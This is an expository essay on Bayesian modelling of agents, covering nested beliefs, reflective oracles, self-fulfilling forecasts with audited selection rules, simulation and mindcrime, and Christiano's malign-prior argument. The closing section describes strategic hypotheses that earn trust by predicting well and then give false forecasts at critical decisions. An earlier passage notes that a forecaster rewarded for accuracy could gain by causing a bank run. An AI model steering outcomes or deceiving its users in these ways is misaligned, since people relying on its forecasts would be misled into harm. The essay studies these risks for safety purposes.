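Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, illustrates nested beliefs with a well-known puzzle. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday: 15, 16 or 19 May, 17 or 18 June, 14 or 16 July, and 14, 15 or 17 August. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date and knows that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, because they contain the 19th and the 18th, which each appear only once on the list, and Bernard would have known the date from either. Bernard says he now knows, which rules out the 14th, since it appears in both remaining months. Albert says he knows too, so the month must be July, because August would leave him two dates. The birthday is 16 July. Neither man names a month or day, so their statements help only a listener who models what each speaker knows about the other's knowledge.

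Gmytrasiewicz uses a general framework for such reasoning, the interactive POMDP. It extends the POMDPs used in inverse planning by making a model of the other agent part of the hidden state. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 agent it faces, and agents at higher levels can consider models from every level below their own. The agent updates its beliefs by

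b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) P(a | m) P(s′ | s, a, c) P(o | s′, a, c) P(m′ | m, s′, a, c)

Here b is the agent's belief, s is the physical state, m is a model of the other agent, a is the other agent's action, c is the agent's own action, and o is what the agent then observes. Primes mark values after the actions, and the sum runs over s, m and a. The two new factors are P(a | m), which predicts the other agent's action, and the last factor, which predicts how the other agent's beliefs will change.

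How many levels of reasoning an agent uses can matter as much as what it wants. In the game of matching pennies, Ana and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ana wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose a level-0 Ben usually plays heads out of habit. A level-1 Ana plays heads to match him, and a level-2 Ben expects that and plays tails. A level-3 Ana then plays tails, and a level-4 Ben plays heads. Ben wants to win at both level 2 and level 4, but he plays tails at level 2 and heads at level 4.

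Ana can infer Ben's level from his choices. Suppose she thinks levels 0 and 2 are equally likely, and expects tails with probability 0.4 from a level-0 Ben and 0.9 from a level-2 Ben. Three tails in a row multiply the odds in favour of level 2 by (0.9/0.4)³, or about 11, which raises the probability that Ben is level 2 to 0.92.

Stopping the nesting at a finite level ensures that each model produces a prediction in finite time. But then no agent can model another as more sophisticated than itself. If Ana's models stop at level 2 and Ben reasons at level 4, none of her hypotheses about him is true. Game theorists often assume unlimited nesting instead, although Gmytrasiewicz cites an argument that people can't achieve it in practice.

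### Players who learn to predict each other

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to start out playing an equilibrium. For example, someone whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock might naturally choose paper.

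In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can still end up close to an equilibrium. Their players repeat the same game forever, see every past action, know their own payoffs, and choose the strategy they expect to give them the highest payoff. They don't have to know the other players' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Each player's beliefs must also meet Blackwell and Dubins' condition of absolute continuity, which requires them to give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. The players' forecasts then approach the true probabilities, and play eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

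A player can meet the condition by giving the others' real strategies positive prior probability, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. With the diner, the observer only had to include enough hypotheses. But with two Bayesian players, adding hypotheses to Ana's list can change her best strategy, possibly to one that isn't on Ben's list. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect one another to use that class.

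*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the class consists of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever, including one that has no set round and so never defects first. If Ana expects Ben to use one of these strategies, she does best to cooperate until she thinks he is likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

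This no longer holds if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. After defecting, Ana may now want to cooperate again, in case Ben is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the class does that. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting.

In 1997 the economist John Nachbar published an impossibility result about such classes. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, the result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and knowing the opponent's move is an advantage. No class of strategies can have all of these properties:

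- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in the class.
- For every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised one gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Deterministic strategies cause trouble. If Ana and Ben had both learned to predict each other, she would match his next move and he would avoid hers, but they can't both succeed in the same round. Randomising would solve this, but a Bayesian has a reason to toss a coin only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if a small random number is added to each payoff, such exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn to predict each other.

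### Reflective oracles

There is also a problem of endless regress. If Ana predicts Ben by running his program, and his program predicts Ana by running hers, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this by letting every program consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a probability p, and the answer O must satisfy two rules:

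O(T, x, p) = 1 if T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p

O(T, x, p) = 0 if T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p

If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random. This happens when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and it can happen when T might run forever.

Letting the oracle answer some queries randomly prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

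A player can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails. Let V(H) and V(T) be the payoffs the player expects from each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(H) − V(T) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is 1 and the player chooses heads. If the two are worth the same, the oracle can answer at random, and the player loses nothing by following it. Coin tossing can therefore arise in matching pennies although neither player sets out to randomise.

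The strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle include every computable strategy. They also include the best strategy for a Bayesian player who considers every strategy in this class possible, so each player's hypotheses can include the other player. Nachbar's result doesn't rule this out, because the class lacks the third property on his list. One of its randomised strategies goes through a list of all programs and, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program t. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually takes an action that the randomised strategy would never take.

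Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either. The class is too small to allow payoffs that differ by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply the missing construction and proof.

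Players who don't know the rules of the game may still fail to reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ana repeats heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads. Ana wins when their choices match, which happens in two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by always playing heads, and Ben could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Both give the truth a positive probability, but each starts out nearly certain that any change would mean losing forever, so neither tries one and collects the evidence for the truth.

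Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling: picking a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches one.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but it can't compute how close it has come. All the players must also use the same oracle, and so share its arbitrary answers. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Their work shows that Bayesian agents can consistently include one another in their world models, but it is much weaker evidence that real agents would learn to predict one another.

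A predictor is also part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to an agent that predicts its own future actions, much as it would predict another agent's, instead of planning them. It then uses that prediction to choose its next action. With a reflective oracle, the resulting strategy is one the agent considered possible. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 framework for multi-agent learning by Alexander Meulemans and others when discussing the difficulty of modelling a world that contains the predictor. This difficulty becomes practical for a question-answering system when people read its answers.

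### When a forecast changes the event

Sociologists call a forecast that brings about the event it predicts a self-fulfilling prophecy. Economists use the term reflexivity, and machine-learning researchers use performative prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues describe these as rediscoveries of one phenomenon, in which a prediction affects what it describes once people act on it.

Let f(q) be the probability of a bank run after someone publishes the forecast q. A forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f. Suppose f(q) is 0.1 when q is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Then 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent forecasts.

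Now suppose a high forecast prompts the government to guarantee deposits. The probability of a run is 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, so no forecast equals the probability of a run that results from it.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run if alarm spreads | Chance of a run if alarm brings a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
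| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When alarm spreads, the two consistent forecasts can't be separated by accuracy, because each has an expected log loss of about 0.47 bits, although one makes a run nine times as likely as the other. If alarmed depositors caused a run with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, a forecast of 0.99 would have an expected loss of only 0.08 bits. The choice of training signal therefore matters, because a forecaster rewarded for low loss on real outcomes would do better in that case by causing the run.

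In the guarantee case, the most accurate forecast is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.4. Choosing forecasts at random solved the problem for the oracle, but it doesn't here. If the forecaster published 0.4 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, runs would happen half the time, but the chance of a run would be 0.9 whenever depositors had read 0.4. The oracle has to be right only about a program's behaviour averaged over the oracle's random answers, whereas depositors respond to the particular number they see.

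The guarantee case has no consistent forecast because f jumps at 0.5. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the response, at least one consistent forecast must exist. Since f(q) is a probability, f(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the chance of a run falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The only consistent forecast is then 0.5. If alarm spreads instead, so that the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the same range, then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all consistent forecasts. Continuity guarantees at least one consistent forecast, but there may be several.

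It also does not guarantee that a forecaster will find one by revising the forecast. In the smoothed guarantee case, publishing 0.51 makes the chance of a run 0.46. If the forecaster publishes 0.46 instead, the chance becomes 0.66, and publishing 0.66 makes it 0.1. After that, the forecasts alternate between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Treating publication as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues handle this problem by separating what the Predictor estimates from what the system publishes. The published answer is a variable in the world model, and publishing it counts as an intervention, like smashing the bulb in the lamp example. They train the Predictor to estimate what would happen if the system published a particular value. Setting that value may change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones.

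The Predictor treats the forecast as set from outside, not as ordinary evidence, and the difference matters. Suppose one bank in five is weak, weak banks have runs half the time, sound ones 5 per cent of the time, and depositors ignore forecasts. If past forecasters published high numbers only for weak banks, seeing a high forecast raises the probability of a run to 0.5. But if a system publishes a high number for a bank it knows nothing about, the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. A predictor that confused the two cases would wrongly conclude that high forecasts cause runs.

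The posterior is well defined because it depends only on the prior and on data collected before the answer is published. In the case where alarm spreads, suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.3 to the system publishing 0.5 or more, and that the published number has no other connection with the bank's condition. The posterior probability of a run is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

In the guarantee case, the same calculation gives 0.66, even though no consistent forecast exists. Either number would be wrong once published. In the case where alarm spreads, for example, publishing 0.34 would lower the chance of a run to 0.1.

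A separate program called the Scaffold decides what to publish. It looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability, y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Q̃ is the published answer. This is f(q) = q again, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true response. If no value satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can publish one that nearly does. The Scaffold can also withhold an answer.

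The method depends on how well the Predictor estimates people's responses. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the Predictor during training what would happen if it gave various answers, but say that evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. Depositors' reactions to a new and widely trusted forecaster could still differ greatly from anything in those data.

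### Choosing among consistent forecasts

If both 0.1 and 0.9 are consistent, the Scaffold has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people have audited. One criterion they accept is to prefer the forecast that gives a specified harm the lower probability. If the harm is a bank run, the Scaffold publishes 0.1.

A further check, the Guardrail, compares the predicted odds of harm if the system publishes an answer with the odds if it publishes nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is also 0.1 without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds of a run from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, and the Guardrail would withhold the answer if its limit were lower than that.

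Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different possibility, choosing a prediction without considering its consequences, for example by picking the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the one closest to even odds, 0.1 and 0.9 tie. In the smoothed version, the rule would choose 0.5, which would still affect the outcome by making a run five times as likely as a forecast of 0.1 would.

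One might object that this only moves the choice to whoever writes the Scaffold's rule, who still decides whether the bank is likely to have a run. Bengio and colleagues describe a case with even more room for choice, in which a number goes up or down by one at each step. If a system publishes any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will go up, that probability becomes the true one. The system could publish 3/4 whenever the number was below a target and 1/4 whenever it was above. Starting 20 below the target, the number would reach it after 40 steps on average, and every forecast would be accurate.

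They accept that someone has to choose. The design is meant to make any influence over the outcome explicit and open to audit, instead of leaving it to preferences hidden in the Predictor. They argue that the effects of publication are a reason to be careful when turning estimates into published answers, but don't by themselves give the Predictor a reason to pursue goals of its own.

This is a good answer for the bank, where almost everyone would prefer to avoid a run. It is less satisfying for an election where two consistent forecasts favour different candidates, because an audit can show which rule the Scaffold follows but can't make the rule neutral. The number of choices can also grow quickly: if ten unrelated banks each have two consistent forecasts, there are 1,024 consistent combinations, and someone has to decide whether a rule that suits one bank also suits all ten.

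A second forecaster can remove a system's choice between consistent forecasts. Suppose depositors respond to the average of two published forecasts, and the probability of a run is 0.1 if the average is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. The forecasts are consistent if both systems publish 0.1 or both publish 0.9. But once one has published 0.9, the other's only consistent forecast is also 0.9, even if its own rule would have selected 0.1. Each system therefore has to predict what the other will publish, as Ana and Ben do in matching pennies, although here both succeed if they agree. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact.

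## How much detail an accurate model of a person needs

Predicting people who react to predictions takes a more detailed model than predicting what a diner will order. A learner could keep adding detail until its model contained a whole simulated brain. Whether Bayes' rule would favour such a model depends on how much the detail improves the model's forecasts and how much it lowers its prior probability.

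### What extra detail can repay

Suppose a coarse model of a person has an average log loss of 0.6 bits per act, and 0.5 bits of that is irreducible, meaning that the best possible forecaster with the same observations would still lose that much. A more detailed model can then save at most 0.1 bits per act. As in the restaurant calculation, it can overtake the coarse model on average only if

extra description length < n × (ℓ − H)

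Here n is the number of acts observed, ℓ is the coarse model's loss per act, and H is the irreducible part of that loss. For 1,000 acts the right-hand side is 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters of text. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a list of one person's synapses could never save as many bits as it takes to store.

Nobody knows the irreducible loss for real people, but their inconsistency gives a rough estimate. The simulations based on interviews already predicted survey answers almost as well as this inconsistency allows, so more detail probably wouldn't have helped much there unless it helped predict when people would change their minds.

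Detail that applies to many people, like the general account of choice that the diners shared, can be worth far more bits. If it saves 0.1 bits on each of 1,000 acts by each of a billion people, it can justify up to 100 billion extra bits in the model. The limit of 100 bits applies only to detail specific to one person.

The irreducible loss also depends on how much computing the forecaster can do. Suppose the diner starts choosing dishes with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a secret starting number into a long sequence that looks random. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could try every starting number and soon predict every meal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proves that for any forecaster with a realistic limit on running time, the output of a secure generator is almost as unpredictable as coin tosses. That forecaster loses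 about 1 bit per meal indefinitely.

### Short programs that run for a long time

A limit on description length is not a limit on computation. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and |p| is a program's length in bits. Running time appears nowhere in the formula. A program that simulates a person in full could have a high prior if its instructions were short, even if it took longer to run than the age of the universe.

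An exact simulation can even be shorter than a coarse model. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54, which updates each cell in a row based on that cell and its two neighbours. The rule is tiny, but repeating it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. The researchers trained some transformers to predict the row many steps later directly, and let others work through the intermediate rows first.

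With little computing power, the direct models did better. As computing power grew, they seem to have learned more kinds of pattern and how these collide, so their descriptions grew longer. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the total description length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where more computing power usually lets a model find more structure rather than a short exact rule.

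Simulating a person also requires a starting state, which the learner can't observe. A program can avoid storing that state by trying many candidates and keeping those that fit the person's past behaviour. Finzi and colleagues saw signs of this when they hid some of the starting cells in an experiment with a related rule, rule 30. The computing power a network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were running every possible starting row.

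Speed priors make running time count. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study one that replaces the formula above with

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Finding 30 bits of a person's hidden state by trial and error takes about a billion runs, which costs 30 bits, the same as writing them into the program. Under Solomonoff's prior the search would cost almost nothing.

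The running-time penalty for simulating a person's brain is surprisingly small. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001) cites estimates that emulating a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If a coarse model needs a million operations for each second of behaviour, the penalty for emulation is only 27 to 37 bits larger. Emulation can gain at most 100 bits from 1,000 acts, which leaves no more than 73 bits to describe or search for everything specific to the person. The missing brain state is therefore a bigger obstacle than the running time.

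A speed prior can't be used directly either. Filan and colleagues prove that it predicts well when the process behind the data is quick to compute, but the prior itself takes far too long to calculate. In practice, a learner has a fixed computing budget and can't use a hypothesis that exceeds it, even one with a high prior. These budgets are already large: Finzi and colleagues put the training of Llama 3 70B at about 10^25 operations. By Bostrom's estimates, that would be enough to simulate one brain for between 3 and 3,000 years, though no one knows how to write the program.

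### The worry about mindcrime

If a learner did simulate people in detail, the simulations might matter morally. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that a Bayesian AI looking for the most accurate explanation of human behaviour may form models of people that are themselves people, though not necessarily the same people they model. Because a learner considers many hypotheses and discards most, it might create and destroy enormous numbers of these people without anyone intending it.

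Bostrom later named this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that the problem could arise from mundane tasks. Even understanding a toaster oven's instructions involves working out what their writer meant.

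The argument has three premises: accurate prediction requires simulation, the relevant kind of simulation has experiences, and the pressure to predict accurately would be strong enough to make a learner run one.

### Whether accuracy requires simulation

Yudkowsky compares people to planets. Early astronomers described planetary motion with cycles, but later ones deduced Neptune's existence from small deviations in the orbit of Uranus. To predict the orbit accurately enough to notice these deviations, they had to simulate it, calculating moment by moment where a simplified Uranus and the other known planets would be. The simulation left out nearly everything about Uranus except its mass and motion.

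The example therefore supports simulating whatever affects the forecast, which may be very little. Yudkowsky points out that an accurate model must also explain why people talk about subjective experience. But almost everyone says yes when asked whether they are conscious, so a one-line rule predicts that answer with a loss of nearly zero bits. A new argument about consciousness would be much harder to predict. Even in harder cases like this, Centaur and other language models predict a good deal of what people do and say, although nobody built a simulated person into them.

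An efficient model can also work with probabilities instead of individuals. To forecast a bank run, a learner can calculate that 30 per cent of depositors are nervous without modelling any particular one. Arbital accepts that an advanced AI might usually work this way, but argues that a model of a range of possible people could still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. Yudkowsky says the claim that abstraction prevents consciousness would be "very convenient if it were true", but labelling part of a model abstract doesn't remove it from the computation.

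The premise is much stronger for a learner with unlimited computing power. According to Arbital, the best models of humans would then almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. For a learner with limited computing power, the evidence so far favours abstraction, at least for the predictions that researchers have tested.

### Whether a simulation would have experiences

Bostrom (2001) assumes that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example neuron by neuron. He does not assume that behaving like a human is enough. A predictive model is trained only to match behaviour, so this assumption alone doesn't imply that an accurate model is conscious.

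The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a hurricane doesn't make a computer wet. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, answer that a simulated calculator really adds. A simulation reproduces some things and only describes others, depending on which features of the original matter. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description at which those features appear. The levels give very different results when applied to predictive models.

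| What experience depends on | What a predictive model would need |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same responses as a person, however it produces them |
| Information processing | The same kind of processing as a person |
| Physical causal structure | A computer whose hardware has the right structure, whatever program it runs |
| The functions of a living organism | Self-maintenance like an organism's |
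| An organism's interaction with its environment | The right kind of continuing interaction with the world |

If experience depends on information processing, whether a model of a person has experiences depends on how much of that person's processing it reproduces. The diner's agent model, which has only a want, a belief and an error rate, reproduces very little. A neuron-by-neuron simulation would reproduce all of it. If experience instead depends on the functions of a living organism, even that simulation might not have experiences.

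This choice strongly affects Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative assessments of current language models. The probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they distribute their confidence over the levels and how they interpret the evidence. They stress that the range illustrates sensitivity to assumptions and is not an estimate.

A similar dispute concerns the characters that language models portray. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters have minds and that the underlying model is only the engine that simulates them. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites Simon's opposing argument that any experience a transformer had would belong to its internal computation and not automatically to the character. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital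 Minds and Society*, suggest that it could be permissible for a digital actor to play a suffering character, but not if its "method acting" creates an inner model of the character that itself suffers.

Some philosophers would count a model as morally important even if it had no experiences. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several who doubt that moral status requires sentience.

### How far a learner would be pushed

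Current language models do far too little computation per token to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. By Finzi and colleagues' rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. That is enough to simulate a brain for 1.4 milliseconds on the lowest estimate Bostrom cites, and for about a microsecond on the highest. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses enough operations to simulate 14 seconds on the lowest estimate, but nothing in its training specifically rewards using them to simulate neurons.

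Arbital could reply that a person doesn't have to be simulated at the level of neurons. It treats it as almost certain that a coarser simulation could also be conscious, though nobody knows how coarse. The limit on how much detail is worth including doesn't settle this, because a general model of human thought, shared across billions of people, could be very detailed before its length outweighed its benefits. The pressure for accuracy could therefore lead powerful learners to form person-like models, but it won't necessarily do so. Detailed simulated agents might also influence the learner's predictions, which would be a problem whether or not they were conscious.

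### Ruling out personhood

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that examines a program and returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "not a person" for a program that is a person. The learner would run only the models for which the test returned "not a person".

A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless, because it would block every model. Yudkowsky admits he has no better test. Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant consciousness requires significant computation suggests clearing any model that uses less than a set amount of computation. The diner's agent model would pass easily. But nobody knows where to set the limit, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that many existing theories, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems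 are conscious to some degree.

Arbital also warns against treating whole classes of program as safe. Even a model of gravity could in principle run a person, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer. Blocking the obvious ways of modelling people can also favour programs that encode a person in a form the test doesn't recognise. Such a program may predict people very well, and Bayes' rule will then raise its probability.

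The learner can't easily solve the problem, because asking it what people would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought might lead it to simulate them thinking. In the comments on Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the difficulty is so severe. He expects that an AI could predict whether Yudkowsky would object to a given computation without doing anything objectionable, and that it could avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky replies that answering such questions well might involve simulating trillions of Yudkowskys.

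Christiano's view looks more plausible now that language models can discuss personhood using a tiny fraction of the computation estimated for running a brain. But Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about recognising a person in an unfamiliar program, which is harder than discussing personhood.

A learner can refuse to run certain models without discarding the hypotheses behind them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested banning particular ways of evaluating a hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself, and Yudkowsky agreed the distinction was important. The learner could still reason, without running the simulation, about what a simulated person would probably do. If it had to use the coarse model with a loss of 0.6 bits, its forecasts would be worse by at most 0.1 bits per act.

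## Hypotheses that contain strategic agents

A learner usually models agents to predict what they will do. But Solomonoff's list of hypotheses includes every program, and some programs describe whole worlds whose inhabitants might try to influence the learner. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could control many of the predictions that matter most. Researchers call a prior malign if it gives agents like these a large influence. Xu (2020) sets out the argument and the main objections in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

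### A forecast from another universe

The argument starts from the claim that a short program may be enough to describe an inhabited world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes of code, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and 2 more could specify which cell to read as the program's output. Xu puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, but allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Solomonoff's prior does not penalise long running times, so life can take as long as it needs to evolve.

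Suppose the inhabitants discover that their laws of physics can be written as a very short program. They could work out that learners in other worlds give this program a high prior and use its output to make predictions. They don't know which part of their world the program reads, but they can look for places a short program is likely to read and control what happens there. Xu gives an example in which the program simulates our own world. Every hour from the year 2100, it outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't, so anyone who could move the iron would control the program's predictions.

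The inhabitants first have to predict well to gain influence. They simulate other civilisations, find learners that people use for important decisions, and output the data those learners will see. Their program keeps its posterior weight while less accurate programs lose theirs. When a decision they care about comes up, the inhabitants output a false prediction.

Suppose a learner has two remaining hypotheses that have predicted all the data equally well. The direct hypothesis describes the learner's own world and has a posterior of 0.1. The strategic hypothesis describes a world of scheming inhabitants and has a posterior of 0.9. People ask whether running a certain program would cause a disaster. The direct hypothesis, which is true, gives a probability of 0.95, and the strategic one gives 0.01. Weighting these by the posteriors, the learner predicts a probability of about 0.10. If people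 run the program and the disaster happens, the posterior of the strategic hypothesis drops to about 0.09, but only after its inhabitants have got what they wanted.

The convergence theorems don't prevent this. In the deterministic case, a learner whose true hypothesis is 1,000 bits long makes at most 1,000 mistakes. But this bound doesn't limit the harm each mistake does, and the inhabitants can time the mistakes they cause for the decisions that matter.

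Xu argues that the plan to deviate doesn't make the strategic hypothesis longer. The program contains only physics and a starting pattern, and the inhabitants think of the plan themselves.

### Which hypothesis is shorter

The direct hypothesis needs bits of its own to specify which data in its world the learner is seeing. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 270 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes about 60 more. A cleverer description might be shorter, but specifying the laws of physics takes additional bits.

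The strategic hypothesis can save some of these bits, because its inhabitants ignore empty space and concentrate on important predictions. Suppose they choose among a billion billion equally attractive targets, so specifying one takes 60 bits, and try to influence other worlds with a probability of only 1 per cent, which adds 7 more. With Xu's 128 bits, the total is 195, well below 330. With Xu's upper estimate of 1,000 bytes, the total is more than 8,000, and the direct hypothesis is probably much shorter. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so the argument shows only that the strategic hypothesis could be shorter.

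Xu thinks even 1,000 bytes is little compared with the megabyte or more of information a learner would have before making an important decision. But a short program can generate a megabyte of data, so the amount of data doesn't show that the direct hypothesis is long. Any truly random part of the data would add the same length to both hypotheses.

The inhabitants also concentrate on learners whose programming language gives their world a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion learners use such a language, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. By these guesses, the inhabitants gain 30 to 40 bits on the predictions they care about by ignoring everything else. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. A direct program could make the same update if it defined important predictions, but Christiano expects that definition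 to take more bits to specify than a simple universe.

A critic in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants can't know how their program produces its output. Suppose the program has 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, and nothing inside the world indicates which is correct. Intelligence wouldn't help the inhabitants guess, and the critic thinks sensible agents wouldn't spend resources trying.

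Christiano answers that hardly any output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants can ignore rules they cannot control and influence many of the others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or controlling the highest-energy events in their universe. Christiano concedes that an ordinary camera comes earlier in history, when there are fewer interesting things for a rule to pick out, but thinks this effect is small. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on comparing two tiny fractions that neither side can calculate.

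Influence from different worlds might also cancel out, since their inhabitants want different things. Xu suggests that a hundred civilisations could avoid this by each acting with a probability of 1 per cent. To counter this influence, the learner's designers could base their choice of the programming language that defines the prior on historical details that are hard to simulate, so that the inhabitants couldn't tell which learners favour them.

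*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a more basic doubt. If correct reasoning with the universal prior leads to the conclusion that the reasoner may be in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and calling the result an attack seems wrong. Wyeth has since moved partway toward Christiano's view.

### Running time and trained networks

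Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) questions whether inhabitants of a computable world could predict what a learner using it would do. A reply to that post points out that they only need an algorithm that predicts the same data more efficiently than the learner does, not one that reproduces the whole calculation. There are usually faster and slower ways to solve the same problem.

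The argument is weaker under a prior that penalises running time, such as the speed prior. Suppose each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty. If a rough direct predictor takes 10^12 steps and a world needs 10^60 steps to produce a civilisation, the strategic hypothesis has a penalty about 159 bits larger. Xu thinks some worlds might still produce fast enough inhabitants, and cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can spend part of its time running slower, less carefully chosen programs.

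A comment on Wyeth's post considers a learner restricted to programs below a set length and running time. For any program within those limits, the learner makes at most that program's number of mistakes plus its length in bits. The restriction excludes universes that take too long to run, but the bound still doesn't limit how much harm each mistake can do.

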